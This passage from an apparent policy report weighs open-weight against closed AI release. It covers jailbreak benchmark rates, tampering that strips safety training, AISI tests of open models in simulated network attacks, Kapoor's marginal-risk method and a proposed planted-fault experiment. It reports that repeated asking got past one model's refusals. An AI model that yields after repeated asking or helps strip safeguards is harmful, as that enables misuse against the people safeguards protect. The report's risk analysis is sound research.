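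*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested models as agents and found a similar pattern. Attackers succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 70.0% of tests with directly harmful requests and 32.8% of tests with indirect attacks. The model did worse than every proprietary model in the comparison, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, although it completed 61.7% of ordinary tasks. The paper draws a general conclusion about open-weight models, but this result covers only one, which is also older than GPT-5.2.

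The same model, gpt-oss-120b, looks much better in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get past a model's safeguards. Across all the systems tested, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. For gpt-oss-120b the increase was only 3.3 points. Three other open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

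A model can have a small gap between its rates of unsafe answers to plain and disguised requests and still be unsafe. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 40% of plain requests and 38% of disguised ones has a gap of minus 2 points. Another that goes from 2% to 10% has a gap of 8 points but is far safer on both. Still, the benchmark is good evidence against treating open models as uniformly weak.

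A model's robustness to jailbreaks may depend more on its developer's effort than on how it is released. AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request for every system it tested. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that differences in robustness usually come from "how much company effort and resource" goes into defences. Some of that effort goes into filters around hosted models, so a test of a closed service may measure the model and its filters together, while a test of open weights measures only the model.

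All these tests also use the model as its developer published it, which is appropriate for studying accidents and users who make no changes. But someone who wants harmful help can alter an open model first. In TamperBench, described earlier, all 21 open models complied with harmful requests after the most effective tampering.

### The case against open release

The main objection to open release concerns the fourth question, total harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that openness makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. They weigh that benefit against the fact that people can remove an open model's safeguards, developers cannot recall it, and attackers can study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model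 for less than $200.

These drawbacks grow as open models become more capable. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open-weight models matched the cyberattack skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

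Refusals did little to hinder AISI's tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when asked again a few times. Open models were also cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not get as far. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

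Later that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better still. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, used the same 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which it completed in one of ten tries.

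These results measure ability rather than harm. They do not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. An attacker may therefore get much less out of a stronger closed model, but can use all of Kimi K3's ability once its weights are public.

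### Marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues developed a method for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. establish how large the risk is without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
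5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. For instance, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus without checking whether the same information is easy to find online. Such a study can still be correct, but it cannot by itself show that publishing the model increased the danger.

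Kapoor and colleagues then analysed two threats themselves. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce these, and a Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 of them. Open image models made it much easier for people without technical skill to target a particular person, and some of the models ran on a phone. Websites can remove the images and block models made for this purpose, but nobody can withdraw the general-purpose models. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable.

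Later evidence supports that judgement. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This is a closely related harm and the clearest example of open release contributing to large-scale misuse.

The second threat was using AI to find security flaws in software. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had automatic tools, defenders could use AI too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. They said this judgment depended on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

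That judgement may have been right in 2024, but the tests of 2026 mean that it is no longer reliable. Open models can now carry out parts of an attack as well as look for flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues said that different cyber threats need separate analyses. The defenders' advantage has also shrunk to months. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion. Whether attackers or defenders gain more remains uncertain.

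Results in biology show a weakness in judging a release by what it adds to existing models. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that other open models did about as well. By that comparison, publishing gpt-oss-120b added little. But the best models on the test were also within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the ability already available was high.

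Small additions can also build up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose ten releases in a row each increase a certain risk by 5%, which every developer considers acceptable. The total increase is:

1.05<sup>10</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing its model with those available on a fixed earlier date. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Even so, developers could use it much more than they do. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

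### What a discovered fault proves

Supporters of openness often cite faults that outsiders have found in open releases. These discoveries show that outside scrutiny can work, but they do not show that the same faults would have remained in a closed model.

The developer's own staff might have found the same fault a week later. Users of a closed service might also have noticed it, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Some faults exist partly because of the open release. Most template errors arise when many different programs have to format messages for the same weights. A company that runs its model only with its own software has fewer chances to make these errors, so outsiders who correct them are partly fixing a problem that open release caused.

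Counting the faults found in open and closed models does not show whether open release improves reliability, because the total number of faults is unknown. Suppose outsiders find 40 faults in an open model and 25 in a closed one. If the open model had 100 faults and the closed one had 50, outsiders found 40% of the faults in the open model and 50% in the closed one, leaving 60 and 25 undiscovered. With different totals, the same counts could suggest that openness helps.

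Some cases, such as Human Rights Watch's search of LAION-5B and research on models' internal signals, come closer to proving that openness was necessary, because outsiders could not have done this work on a closed project. The company's employees might still have done it, but the public would have had to take their word for it.

The same caution applies to arguments against openness. Misuse of an open model does not prove that openness caused the harm, since the person might have done the same harm with a closed model or without AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that powerful open-weight models have played a part in many misuse incidents. To estimate how many of these incidents open release caused, one would need to know what the same people would have done without access to open models.

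### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could answer the first three questions with an experiment. They would train pairs of small models with the same design, data and safety training. In each pair, they would pick one model at random to publish as weights and offer the other only through a hosted service. Both would have the same publicity, price and reward for reporting faults, because otherwise the more popular model would get more attention.

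Before release, the researchers would plant the same harmless faults in both models and give a sealed list to an outside organisation. The list should include different kinds of fault:

- an error in the chat template
- a wrong conversion between two obscure units
- a mistake that appears only in one language
- a small bias that someone can detect only by comparing many answers

Testers would know that the models contained planted faults, but not what the faults were. No one should use the models for real decisions, and the researchers would publish the list of faults at the end.

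For each fault, they would record the time to the first correct report, the time to a tested fix, and the share of active users with the corrected version after 30 and 90 days. For downloaded models, measuring that share would require volunteers who let their software report which version it runs. The results would have to include faults that nobody finds, because leaving them out would make discovery look faster than it was.

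If testers find 60% of the faults in open models and 40% of those in closed ones within 90 days, the experiment would need about 97 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Ten pairs of models with ten faults in each model would provide about that many, but researchers would need more because a tester who finds one fault in a model may find others in the same way.

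Two more groups would make the results more useful. In one, selected auditors would get full access to a model that stays closed, which would separate the benefit of publication from that of access alone. In the other, the researchers would also publish the training data, to test whether this speeds up discovery or repair.

A cheaper study could compare the number of confirmed faults per user before and after a model's weights are released, using models that developers first offered only as a service, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. This would be weaker evidence, because interest in a model changes quickly after its launch and people tend to find the most obvious faults first.

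Neither study would settle the fourth question. Researchers can plant a wrong unit conversion, but they cannot ethically give dangerous models to a random sample of criminals to measure how many attacks follow. To study deliberate misuse, they have to combine controlled tests of how much a model helps people do harmless versions of dangerous tasks, records of real incidents, and estimates of what attackers could have done with other tools.
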